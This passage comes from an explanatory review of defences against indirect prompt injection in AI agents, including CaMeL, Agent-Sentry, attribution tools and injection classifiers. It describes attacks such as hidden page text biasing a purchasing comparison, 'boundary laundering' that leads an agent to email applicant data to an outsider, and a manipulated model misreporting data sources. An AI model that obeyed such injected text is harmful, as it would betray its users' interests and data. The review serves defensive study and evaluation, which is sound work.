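CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, also uses two models but fixes the whole plan in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that a privileged model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and then writes a short program in Python. A quarantined model without tools handles the untrusted text. An interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, tracks where each value came from and checks the operator's policies before each tool call. For the packaging comparison, the program could look like this:

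```
pages   = [fetch("Alder"), fetch("Birch"), fetch("Cedar")]
emails  = search_inbox("packaging delivery")
report  = quarantined_model("Compare price, delivery, reliability", pages, emails)
show(report)
```

Nothing on Birch's page can add a fifth line to the program. If the privileged model has written an "if" statement, the page can influence which branch the program takes, but both branches were in the plan from the start. As with FIDES, the quarantined model reads the white paragraph and could leave out the complaints.

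However, an assistant using CaMeL can't change its plan in response to what it finds. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined arose because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. If Cedar's page mentions the separate form, an ordinary agent can open that form, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan already allowed for it. Developers must also describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model has to write the code that reads this output before seeing any of it.

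Published results consistently show that CaMeL blocks almost all the attacks in AgentDojo, but they differ on how well it still completes tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that task performance stayed comparable. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo together with AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but scored only 31.0% on completing harmless tasks, and an average run took 26.6 seconds. Sequeira and Iqbal were comparing CaMeL with their own system. They also cite a finding that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, so the choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference.

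Tests with newer models suggest that CaMeL lowers task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that one agent divides among four others. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

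Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on a version of AgentDojo rebuilt for teams of agents, with 949 attack runs per model. CaMeL cut the share of successful attacks from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't measure whether labelling helps that model. They warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since entrants in a large public competition found attacks that worked on every leading model included.

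### How labels get lost

The few attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all worked because one agent passed untrusted text to another, which treated it as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", and they demonstrated it with three agents that each ran CaMeL correctly. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge each kept the text in a variable. The agent in charge then pasted the summary into its message to a third agent, which read the injected instruction as part of its orders and sent the email.

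The same could happen if the firm used one agent for research and another for purchasing. The research agent's report would have level 0 at first, but the purchasing agent would give it level 1 because it arrived in the place reserved for instructions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which splits every message between agents into two parts. One part holds instructions, and the interpreter rejects it if it depends on any tool's output. The other holds data, which keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving agent's privileged model. No attack in their tests succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but it lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

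Labels can also disappear inside a single program. Suppose the privileged model writes these lines:

```
choice = "Alder"
if birch_rating > 4:
    choice = "Birch"
```

If Birch's page gives a rating of 3, the program skips the last line and `choice` is still "Alder", which the trusted model wrote. But the page determined the result, since a rating of 5 would have changed it. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and colleagues showing that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies and leave the variable with a trusted label. Multi-CaMeL uses the same interpreter and has the same flaw. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to Python's flexible features, which make programs hard to analyse, and proposes a simpler language designed for security.

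### Agent-Sentry: comparing an action with earlier ones

FIDES and CaMeL enforce fixed rules, so they block Cedar's form along with Birch's tricks. Agent-Sentry, released in March 2026, uses the origin of data as evidence instead. Sequeira and Iqbal designed it to learn which combinations of tools and sources are normal for a particular agent, and to block actions that depart from them.

For each run, Agent-Sentry builds a graph that links every argument of every tool call to the places where its value came from. One of the things it calculates from the graph is how many untrusted retrievals in a row lie behind an argument. If $S(a)$ is the set of sources for argument $a$, the depth is

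$d(a) = \max_{c \in S(a)} \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \text{ is not an untrusted retrieval} \\ 1 + \max_{b \in \text{args}(c)} d(b) & \text{if } c \text{ is an untrusted retrieval} \end{cases}$

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find Birch's website and order 500 boxes. The quantity and the search terms both come from the request, so they have depth 0. The web search is an untrusted retrieval, so the address it returns has depth 1. Opening Birch's page at that address is another untrusted retrieval, so a bank account number taken from the page has depth 2.

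Sequeira and Iqbal consider a depth of two or more typical of an injection that has passed through several sources. But most legitimate research also involves searching for a page and then opening it, so depth alone would cause many false alarms. Agent-Sentry therefore combines depth with other evidence in three stages.

The first stage sorts each action into allow, block or unclear. One version uses a statistical model with 17 measurements, including the depth, the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources and the number of earlier actions. The other version uses rules that combine 11 handwritten checks, one of which compares the depth with the highest value seen in harmless runs. The system then checks unclear actions against a list of values from earlier harmless runs, such as known recipients. If that doesn't settle the matter, an LLM decides after reading the user's request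 and a short extract from the source.

A case from the tests shows why the origin of a value matters. In some tasks the user wants to email a woman called Lily White, while in others an injected instruction tells the agent to email her. A list of approved addresses must either let the attack through or block the legitimate tasks. Agent-Sentry records that the address came from an untrusted document, passes the case to the LLM, and blocks the email if the user didn't ask for it.

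Sequeira and Iqbal tested the system by replaying recorded runs of seven simulated agents. They had 670 runs from the original tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, of which 126 were harmless. Because this was too few to learn from, they generated a larger set of 5,380 runs, with 3,299 harmless ones and 2,081 successful attacks.

| Learned from | Tested on | Version | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
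|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated runs | Other generated runs | Statistical | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Generated runs | Other generated runs | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Generated runs | Original runs | Statistical | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Generated runs | Original runs | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Original runs | Other original runs | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Original runs | The same runs | Rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |

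The figures in the paper's summary come from the last row, for which Sequeira and Iqbal tested Agent-Sentry on the same runs they had used to fit its rules and list of known values. They defend this as a fair comparison with systems whose policies also cover every task. But an operator installing Agent-Sentry would face new requests, so the rows with separate test runs are a better guide. In those rows, Agent-Sentry wrongly blocked between 13% and 36% of harmless runs on the original tasks.

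The losses come largely from the kind of task that FIDES also loses. Users in the original benchmarks tend to say something like "read the file and pay the bill", which leaves an important detail, such as the account to pay, to the file. A legitimate payment then looks much like an injected one. In the generated set, users usually give such details themselves.

Sequeira and Iqbal's system blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of injections across three styles of attack wording. This fits their claim that the system responds more to where values came from than to how the attacker phrased the instruction. A convincing forged invoice remains hard to catch because it contains no suspicious command for the LLM to detect.

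The graph also depends partly on the agent's model. Agent-Sentry instructs the model to report the source of each argument, and a manipulated model could report a false one. The software checks some of these reports, for example by searching untrusted documents for a value that the model attributed to the user. Sequeira and Iqbal say that such checks reduce the problem but don't remove it. They also exclude attacks that change only what the agent writes. Agent-Sentry might therefore stop an order to Birch, but it would not examine the comparison that led the employee to request the order.

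### Marks for the model and marks for people

FIDES, CaMeL and Agent-Sentry use program code to decide what to do about untrusted data, whereas marks in the model's input leave that decision to the model. Spotlighting, a well-known version that Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin more obvious to the model. For example, the application might insert a special character between all the words of Birch's page, so that the mark runs through the whole text and not just its edges. Spotlighting is easy to add to an existing application but, like other markers, it depends on the model's training. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was substantially more secure than spotlighting on AgentDojo.

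Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, build the mark into the model. Their provenance-aware transformer, published in September 2026, gives every token a number for its origin: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own earlier text, 2 for the user and 3 for outside content. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most LLMs, and it uses a calculation called attention to determine how strongly each token draws on the others. Normally the attention score depends only on what the tokens contain. The new design adds a term for their origins:

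$a_{ij} = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b(r_i, r_j)$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the model's internal representations of two tokens, $d$ is the length of each representation, and $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the tokens' origin numbers. The model learns $b$ during training. $b(1,3)$, which applies when the model's own text draws on outside content, becomes strongly negative, while $b(1,2)$, which applies when it draws on the user's text, stays near zero. The design also adds a learned signal for the origin to each token before processing starts.

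In tests on four sets of injections, almost no attacks succeeded, and the model followed ordinary instructions about as well as before. It also resisted attackers who had full access to its internal workings. However, the formal goal of preserving normal behaviour covers only origins 0 to 2, and the purchasing assistant needs prices from pages with origin 3. The operator must also be able to retrain the model, which rules out most commercial models rented over the internet. The mark also depends on the application labelling text correctly. If the employee pasted Birch's page into the chat, the white paragraph would count as the user's own text.

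Marks can also inform people. Even if the model ignored the white paragraph, the comparison would still contain Birch's claims about itself, and a taint label can show the employee where they came from. People may not notice or understand such labels on screen, however. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes material that influenced a decision from evidence that supports it. A label of 0 means that untrusted content may have influenced the comparison, not that the comparison is wrong.

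### What happens when a model is warned

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested whether a plain warning makes a model disregard an untrusted passage. In October 2026, they gave two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, 200 multiple-choice questions each and added an excerpt that looked like a page from a question-and-answer website. In the excerpt, either a professor or somebody's dog "thinks" that a particular option is correct. That option was wrong for all of Gemma's questions and for 188 of Qwen's. In half of these tests, they put a one-sentence warning before the excerpt, saying that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer or follow its instructions.

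Guo and colleagues ran every question 200 times in each condition and measured how much more often the model chose the suggested option than it did with no excerpt. They expressed this difference as a change in log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing that option. A change of zero means the excerpt had no effect.

| Model | Suggestion from | Shift without warning | Shift with warning |
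|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Professor | 3.67 | 1.71 |
| Qwen | Dog | 2.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma | Professor | 3.60 | 2.06 |
| Gemma | Dog | 3.18 | 1.63 |

The warning roughly halved the effect in each case. If Qwen would choose an option 25% of the time without any excerpt, a shift of 3.67 raises this to about 93%, and a shift of 1.71 still raises it to about 65%. In a related test, the models moved slightly towards the suggested answer even when the prompt attributed it to a malicious actor trying to mislead them.

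Larger models may respond better to warnings. The excerpts also offered an opinion instead of giving the model a command, so the experiment is closer to Birch's false delivery figure, or to a line such as "responsible buyers always choose Birch", than to the white paragraph. For that kind of influence, an operator should keep the taint label on whatever the model writes after reading a page, even if the operator has warned the model about that page.

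## How can a finished answer or action be traced back to its source?

To find out why the assistant recommended Birch, the manager has to trace the recommendation back to particular pages and emails, because a taint label doesn't show the reason. Researchers call this tracing attribution.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "contributive" attribution, which finds what caused a statement, from "corroborative" attribution, which finds what supports it. If the model misreads Alder's price of £12 as £21, Alder's page caused the wrong figure but doesn't support it.

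An investigator can look for the source in four ways.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for citations | The model named this source | Whether the source affected the answer |
| Compare the texts | The output resembles this source | Whether the output came from it |
| Remove the source and run the model again | The output depended on this source | Whether the source is true or malicious |
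| Read the model's attention | The model's calculation drew on this source | Whether the output would have changed without it |

### Citations and text similarity

Citations are easy to produce, and the employee can click on them. But the model writes a citation the same way it writes the rest of its answer, so a citation isn't a record of how the model reached that answer. For example, the assistant could recommend Birch because of the white paragraph but cite Birch's price list.

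Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, measured how well models identify the sources of their own answers. They used 500 question-document pairs from each of five datasets. After a model answered a question, they gave it the question, the answer and the document with numbered sentences, and asked which sentences had contributed to the answer. The sentences it picked alone led to the same answer in an average of 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash.

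These models are older, and newer ones may do better. The tested models also had to name their sources after answering, whereas many assistants insert citations as they write. The test checked whether the sentences a model named were enough to produce the answer, not whether the model had used them. The share of citations that reflect what a model used could therefore be higher or lower.

Text similarity can trace an answer without relying on the model's account. Software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the passages closest to the answer. This can link "Birch is very reliable" to Birch's claim of "industry-leading reliability" despite the different wording, but it may also link the sentence to Cedar's page if Cedar advertises reliability too. When Lin and colleagues kept only the most similar tenth of each document, that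 text reproduced the answer in only 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. An instruction to leave out complaints would be especially hard to find this way, because nothing in the finished comparison resembles it.

### Removing one source

A counterfactual test is more direct, because the investigator runs the model again without the suspect source. An LLM gives a probability to every possible next token, so software can calculate how likely the model was to produce a particular output. The score of source $i$ is the fall in that probability when the investigator leaves the source out:

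$s_i = p(\text{output} \mid \text{all sources}) - p(\text{output} \mid \text{all sources except } i)$

Suppose the assistant recommends Birch with probability 0.90 when it reads everything and 0.30 when Birch's page is removed. The page's score is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. If removing Cedar's page lowers the probability only to 0.88, that page's score is 0.02.

The score of 0.60 shows that Birch's page mattered, but an honest page with good prices could have the same effect. The manager can test the hidden text separately by deleting only the white paragraph. If the probability then falls from 0.90 to 0.35, that paragraph accounts for 0.55 of the 0.60.

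Removing a passage can also show whether it caused the model to omit something. The investigator runs the model 100 times with the white paragraph and 100 times without it, and counts how many answers mention the late deliveries. If 5 answers mention them with the paragraph and 92 without it, the paragraph suppressed the complaints. This method also works for actions, such as placing an order, and for commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. The investigator needs the saved prompt and the same version of the model.

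### Two pages with the same text

Removing one source at a time can fail when two sources contain the same text. Suppose the assistant also opened a trade directory that had copied Birch's page, including the white paragraph. Either copy alone is enough to change the model's answer.

| Birch's page | Directory page | Probability of recommending Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.90 |
| Removed | Kept | 0.90 |
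| Kept | Removed | 0.90 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.30 |

Removing either page alone changes nothing, so each has a score of 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. An investigator who tests the pages one at a time would wrongly clear them both.

Testing combinations reveals the effect. The average probability is 0.90 in the two rows that keep Birch's page and (0.90 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.60 in the two rows that remove it. Birch's page now has a score of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and so does the directory.

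The score still shrinks as the number of copies grows. With five copies, removing one matters only when the other four are also missing, which happens in one of the 16 combinations. Each copy's score would be 0.60 / 16, or about 0.04. An investigator can avoid this by grouping pages with nearly identical text and removing each group as a unit.

### ContextCite: testing random combinations

Twenty sources have more than a million possible combinations, which is too many to test. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues released in 2024, tests a small random sample of them.

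1. The software divides the material into sources, usually single sentences.
2. It draws a random subset, keeping each source with probability one half. It records $v_i = 1$ if it kept source $i$ and $v_i = 0$ if it removed it.
3. It calculates $f(v)$, the probability that the model would write the original statement after reading only that subset.
4. After repeating this for perhaps 32 subsets, it fits a linear model to the results:

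$\log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \ldots + w_d v_d$

Here $d$ is the number of sources, $b$ is a constant, and each weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. The left side uses log-odds because a probability can't exceed 1 but a sum of weights can. A linear model fitted directly to the four probabilities in the two-page example would have a constant of 0.45 and two weights of 0.30, so it would predict a probability of 1.05 with both pages present.

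A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and ContextCite exploits this with a technique called the lasso. The lasso chooses the weights that minimise

$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( g(v_j) - b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_{ji} \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$

where $g(v_j)$ is the log-odds measured for subset $j$. The first part penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights, which pushes the weights of irrelevant sentences to zero. The number of subsets needed then grows roughly with $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

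Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. With 32 subsets, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed text similarity, average attention and removing one sentence at a time.

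In tests on indirect prompt injections, ContextCite also ranked the injected text as the most influential source in more than 95% of cases, although some of the test sets were small, including one with 20 handwritten attacks. Someone who already suspects an answer would therefore usually find the injection by reading the top-ranked sentence first. The figure isn't a detection rate, because every answer has a top-ranked sentence, even when there was no attack.

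In one exception, an injection told the model to mention 10-ball pool in an answer about a professional pool player. The answer changed only slightly, and ContextCite ranked the injected sentence in the top three but not first. In another, the model refused to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a genuine sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the injected text, so the sentence was the real cause but not an attack.

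Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fit poorly when many sources contain the same information. In the two-page example, the plain linear fit is off by 0.15 for every combination. They suggest setting aside a few subsets and checking whether the fitted model predicts them correctly. If the predictions are wrong, the investigator shouldn't rely on the scores.

A statement that follows from an earlier one can also appear to have no source. Suppose the answer reads "Birch is the most reliable supplier. We recommend Birch." When ContextCite traces the second sentence, it keeps the first in place. The first sentence alone may lead the model to recommend Birch, regardless of what it has read, so the investigator should trace that sentence too. Deleting sentences from the context can also change the meaning of those that remain, such as when "they" loses the name it referred to.

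ContextCite uses about 32 times as much compute as generating the original answer. The extra runs can be done in parallel, and an operator needs them only for answers that someone questions.

### Cheaper tracing with attention

Later methods try to reduce the computation this takes. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up the removal of one source at a time, partly by using a smaller model in place of the original, but the scores became less faithful as the smaller model shrank. *TracLLM* (2025) adapts tracing to models that read very long texts, applies it to investigations after an attack, and leaves further speed improvements for future work.

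Attention weights offer a shortcut for tracing an output to its source because the model already calculates them while writing. A transformer has many attention heads, and each assigns its own weights to earlier tokens. Averaging these weights across heads is unreliable. In the ContextCite experiments, the average came close to ContextCite's results for Llama 3 8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. Some heads help show where a statement came from, while others put their weight on seemingly unrelated words.

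Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced AT2, which learns how much to rely on each head. It calculates the score of source $i$ as

$w_i = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(i)$

where $A_h(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the source, averaged over the statement's tokens, and $\theta_h$ is the learned importance of that head. To learn these values, the software removes random parts of many example texts and finds the combination of heads that best predicts the effect.

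Training AT2 took about 64,000 runs of the model, with 32 removals for each of 2,000 examples. After that, tracing a new answer took less than half as long as a single run. AT2 was as accurate as ContextCite's approach with many subsets, and it worked about as well when trained on general examples as on examples of the specific task. It can also trace a conclusion to sentences in the model's intermediate reasoning, which would help if the assistant wrote several pages of notes before recommending Birch.

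AT2 needs access to the model's internal calculations, which most commercial providers don't offer. Its scores are predictions of how removing a passage would affect the output, and it learned to make them from ordinary questions and summaries. An operator could use AT2 to pick out a few suspicious passages, then remove them to check whether the output changes.

### BLIP: finding passages that reproduce the answer

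BLIP, which Lin and colleagues published in August 2026, looks for a small set of passages from which the same model gives the same answer. They developed it partly for journalists who were extracting officers' names from police records, where a single case file could run to 35 pages. A short set of passages lets a reader check an answer without reading the whole file.

BLIP first divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and answer. It adds blocks in that order until the model gives the original answer again, switching to a faster search if this takes too many blocks. It then deletes sentences from the blocks it added. Each time a deletion leaves the answer unchanged, it doubles the number of sentences it tries to delete next. If a deletion changes the answer, it goes back to deleting one sentence. It stops when removing any single sentence would change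 the answer. A second LLM can judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on seven datasets, five with questions about scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, contracts and medical research, and two with questions about tables. BLIP's accuracy, meaning how often its passages reproduced the answer, was 100% on all seven. This follows from the design, since BLIP keeps only passages that it has already checked reproduce the answer.

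The size and cost are more informative. On the five document datasets, the recommended version kept between about 3% and 11% of the text and cost between 1.1 and 1.4 times as much as the original question. On one of these datasets, deleting one sentence at a time from the full text cost more than 100 times as much. For the table questions, where the correct rows were known, BLIP returned exactly those rows in at least 96% of cases. Eight people who used its passages to check answers rated them 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity.

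A passage that reproduces an answer may still be false. Birch's claim that 98% of its deliveries arrive on time could be enough to make the model call Birch reliable, whether or not the claim is true. The passage may even be irrelevant. Lin and colleagues describe a question about a paper's publication year, for which BLIP could return an entry from the paper's reference list that happens to have the same year. A model asked for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 could likewise give the right answer from the number 3 alone.

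BLIP also finds passages that are enough to produce the answer, but they may not be the ones that actually caused it. In the two-page example, it would return one copy of the white paragraph, which is better than finding nothing. But if Birch's advertising alone is also enough to make the model recommend Birch, BLIP might return the advertising instead of the white paragraph. BLIP can look for several separate sets of passages, and searching for five raised the cost to about 1.8 times that of the original question.

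Omissions are even harder to trace. BLIP might keep Birch's advertising and drop the warehouse emails, and the model would again recommend Birch without mentioning late deliveries. The remaining passages reproduce the answer, but the complaints are now missing because the model never saw them, so nothing in the result would point to the white paragraph.

### NeuroTaint: tracing an action through a whole log

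ContextCite and BLIP trace a single answer to text in the model's context. The February order depended on a note saved in January, so an investigator must also trace where the note came from. NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues released in April 2026, does this by auditing an agent's log for all three routes of influence: carried-over content, changed decisions and reused memory.

NeuroTaint builds a graph with a node for each tool call and links that show where untrusted content could have travelled. For the purchasing assistant, one path would run from the fetch of Birch's page to the saved note, then to the February session that read the note, and finally to the order. NeuroTaint stores the taint label with the note and restores it when a later session retrieves the note. Retrieval alone doesn't trigger a report. When the agent uses a sink, such as the ordering tool, NeuroTaint checks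 every source with a path to that sink.

The first check searches the tool call for the source's content in four stages, from fast and exact to slower and more general.

1. NeuroTaint adds a unique random code to the source's text when the agent reads it. If the code turns up in the tool call, the agent copied it from there.
2. It looks for shared wording. It finds the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of at least 0.15 counts as a match.
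3. It compares embeddings to catch rewritten content. The usual threshold is a similarity of 0.60, rising to 0.85 for content retrieved from memory.
4. It splits a long source into chunks and compares each one, because a short injection has little effect on the embedding of a whole page.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint checks whether the source changed the agent's decision. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks an LLM whether the agent would still have made the same call. This version of the removal test takes less compute because the LLM predicts what the agent would have done, so the agent isn't rerun. NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, so it could miss the two-page case, where the LLM would be right to predict that the agent would have acted the same way with only one copy replaced.

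Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks (software toolkits for building agents). In half of the scenarios, untrusted content reaches or influences a sink. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and counted a detection if NeuroTaint flagged at least three runs. They ran FIDES on the same scenarios for comparison.

They summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flags that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of real cases that the tool flags:

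$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both numbers are high. The last column of the table shows what a tool would score by flagging every scenario.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 | 200 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 | 200 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 | 1.000 |
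| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 | 0.667 |

FIDES scored lower on TaintBench than a tool that flags everything, which suggests that the benchmark is a poor test of what FIDES is for. Its designers built it to block forbidden actions, not to determine afterwards whether content had actually flowed along a permitted path. FIDES also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which may reflect how Cai and colleagues connected it to those frameworks.

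Cai and colleagues built TaintBench around the flows that NeuroTaint targets, and several groups of scenarios correspond directly to NeuroTaint's checks. They finalized the labels before comparing the tools, but that doesn't remove NeuroTaint's advantage. On two existing benchmarks, the tools scored almost the same, with F1 scores of 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent and 0.760 each on a selection of cases from ToolEmu. Those benchmarks record whether an agent did something unsafe, not where the content came from, so they can't show which tool traces content better. NeuroTaint's lead on TaintBench is good evidence that its extra checks find flows that path labels miss, but the size of the lead probably wouldn't carry over to other settings.

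NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 cases in which a source changed a decision without leaving any text behind, and 28 of the 30 cases in which a source's influence crossed between sessions or agents. Most of its misses involved content that agents had paraphrased several times. It also wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output only shared a topic with an untrusted source. This would be a serious problem for the purchasing assistant, because the three suppliers' pages all discuss boxes, prices and delivery times.

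NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents. Cai and colleagues explain that stronger models can stop an attack before it reaches a sink, but the scenario still counts as a real flow. Some of the "misses" are therefore cases with no flow to find, so the figure doesn't show how well NeuroTaint traces the flows that do occur with a stronger model.

The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per run, so an operator could apply it to every logged session. But NeuroTaint flags harmless flows as well as attacks, so Cai and colleagues passed its 203 flags to a second LLM, which decided whether each action was unsafe enough to block. Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed 179 of the 187 real flows and rejected all 16 false alarms, while GPT-4.1 mini confirmed only 126 of the real flows. The content in these scenarios was usually an obvious placeholder for something sensitive or malicious,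 and the reviewer had instructions to treat test markers as unsafe. It would have far fewer clues when judging a recommendation that subtly favours one supplier.

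## How do automated checks decide that an interaction is suspicious?

Tracing can link the February order to Birch's page, but it would also link an honest comparison to the honest pages it drew on, so a link alone doesn't show that an interaction is suspicious. An operator also can't trace every session by hand, so software has to pick out those worth investigating. The software can examine the incoming text, the model's internal calculations as it reads that text, the answer or action the model proposes, or the pattern across many sessions.

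### Screening incoming text

The simplest checks use ordinary code rather than a model. They can flag the white paragraph because its text is the same colour as the background. Zhang and colleagues also suggest counting invisible characters and measuring the number of tokens per character, because disguised text tends to break into many rare tokens.

To catch instructions in plain sight, operators use a classifier, usually a small language model that gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Developers train it on thousands of texts that they have labelled as harmless ($y = 0$) or as injections ($y = 1$). For each text with score $s$, the training software calculates a penalty:

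$L = -\left[ y \log s + (1 - y) \log (1 - s) \right]$

An injection that scores 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total penalty, while one that scores 0.1 adds about 2.30. The software repeatedly adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower this total, which pushes the scores towards the labels.

The operator then chooses a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it. One way is to score 1,000 harmless pages and set the threshold so that only ten exceed it, which gives a false alarm rate of 1%. The detection rate is the share of injections that exceed the same threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless pages.

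Google uses classifiers of this kind to screen the emails and files that its assistant Gemini reads. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), the company built them from a catalogue of attacks, collected partly through a programme that rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws. If the classifiers find malicious instructions in only some of the material, Gemini answers from the rest. If they find them in all of it, Gemini gives no answer and can show the user a notice.

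Attackers keep finding new methods, so Google retrains the classifiers. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company adds each new attack to its catalogue and uses a tool called Simula to generate variants. Google trains on some of the variants and keeps others for validation. It then simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other programs with the defence on and off, and compares the results. Retraining takes time, so Google can block an urgent threat with a text-matching rule in the meantime.

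Neither post gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The validation variants also come from the same generator as the training variants, so a good result on them shows that the classifier recognises attacks similar to known ones, but it may still miss new kinds of attack.

### Fifteen open detectors

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested how well such results carry over to new settings. Liu ran fifteen publicly downloadable detectors on text from two simulated agent settings, AgentDojo and τ-bench. In τ-bench, agents handle customer service for a shop and an airline. To get text that was certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without an LLM and saved the results. Liu then replayed the calls with attacks planted in the data to see which results changed. Liu also used BIPIA, an older benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables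 and answers to coding questions.

The table shows five of the detectors. The second column uses each detector's default threshold, and the other columns use a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless texts in that test.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
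| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard had the best results on BIPIA, but on AgentDojo it caught almost no attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. At its default threshold, it flagged at least one harmless result in 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks. One of these results was the message "Password updated", which received a score of 1.00.

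The training data explains much of this. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full examples from BIPIA. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench results containing those instructions and 55.8% of those containing instructions absent from its training data. Training on an attack's wording therefore didn't help PIGuard find it inside a product record. Horizon-Labs's training data included none of the attacks, but it did include instructions planted in documents and tool results, which look like the text an agent reads.

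A vendor's figures may also not hold in other settings. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, Meta reported that Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks on a private dataset at a 1% false alarm rate. In Liu's tests on agents, it caught between 58% and 69%. Even these tests favored the detector, because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used for the test, and the attacks came from fixed templates that weren't designed to evade a particular detector.

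A detector's false alarms can do more harm than the attacks it blocks would have. *AutoDojo* (2026) put PIGuard in front of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model that already resisted more than 90% of the benchmark's fixed attacks. With the detector in place, none of the fixed attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. New attacks that AutoDojo generated still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

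An operator of the purchasing assistant would learn more by running a detector on a few hundred saved supplier pages than from any published ranking. The text's format alone can change the result. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false alarm rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught almost as many attacks.

### Reading the model's internal state

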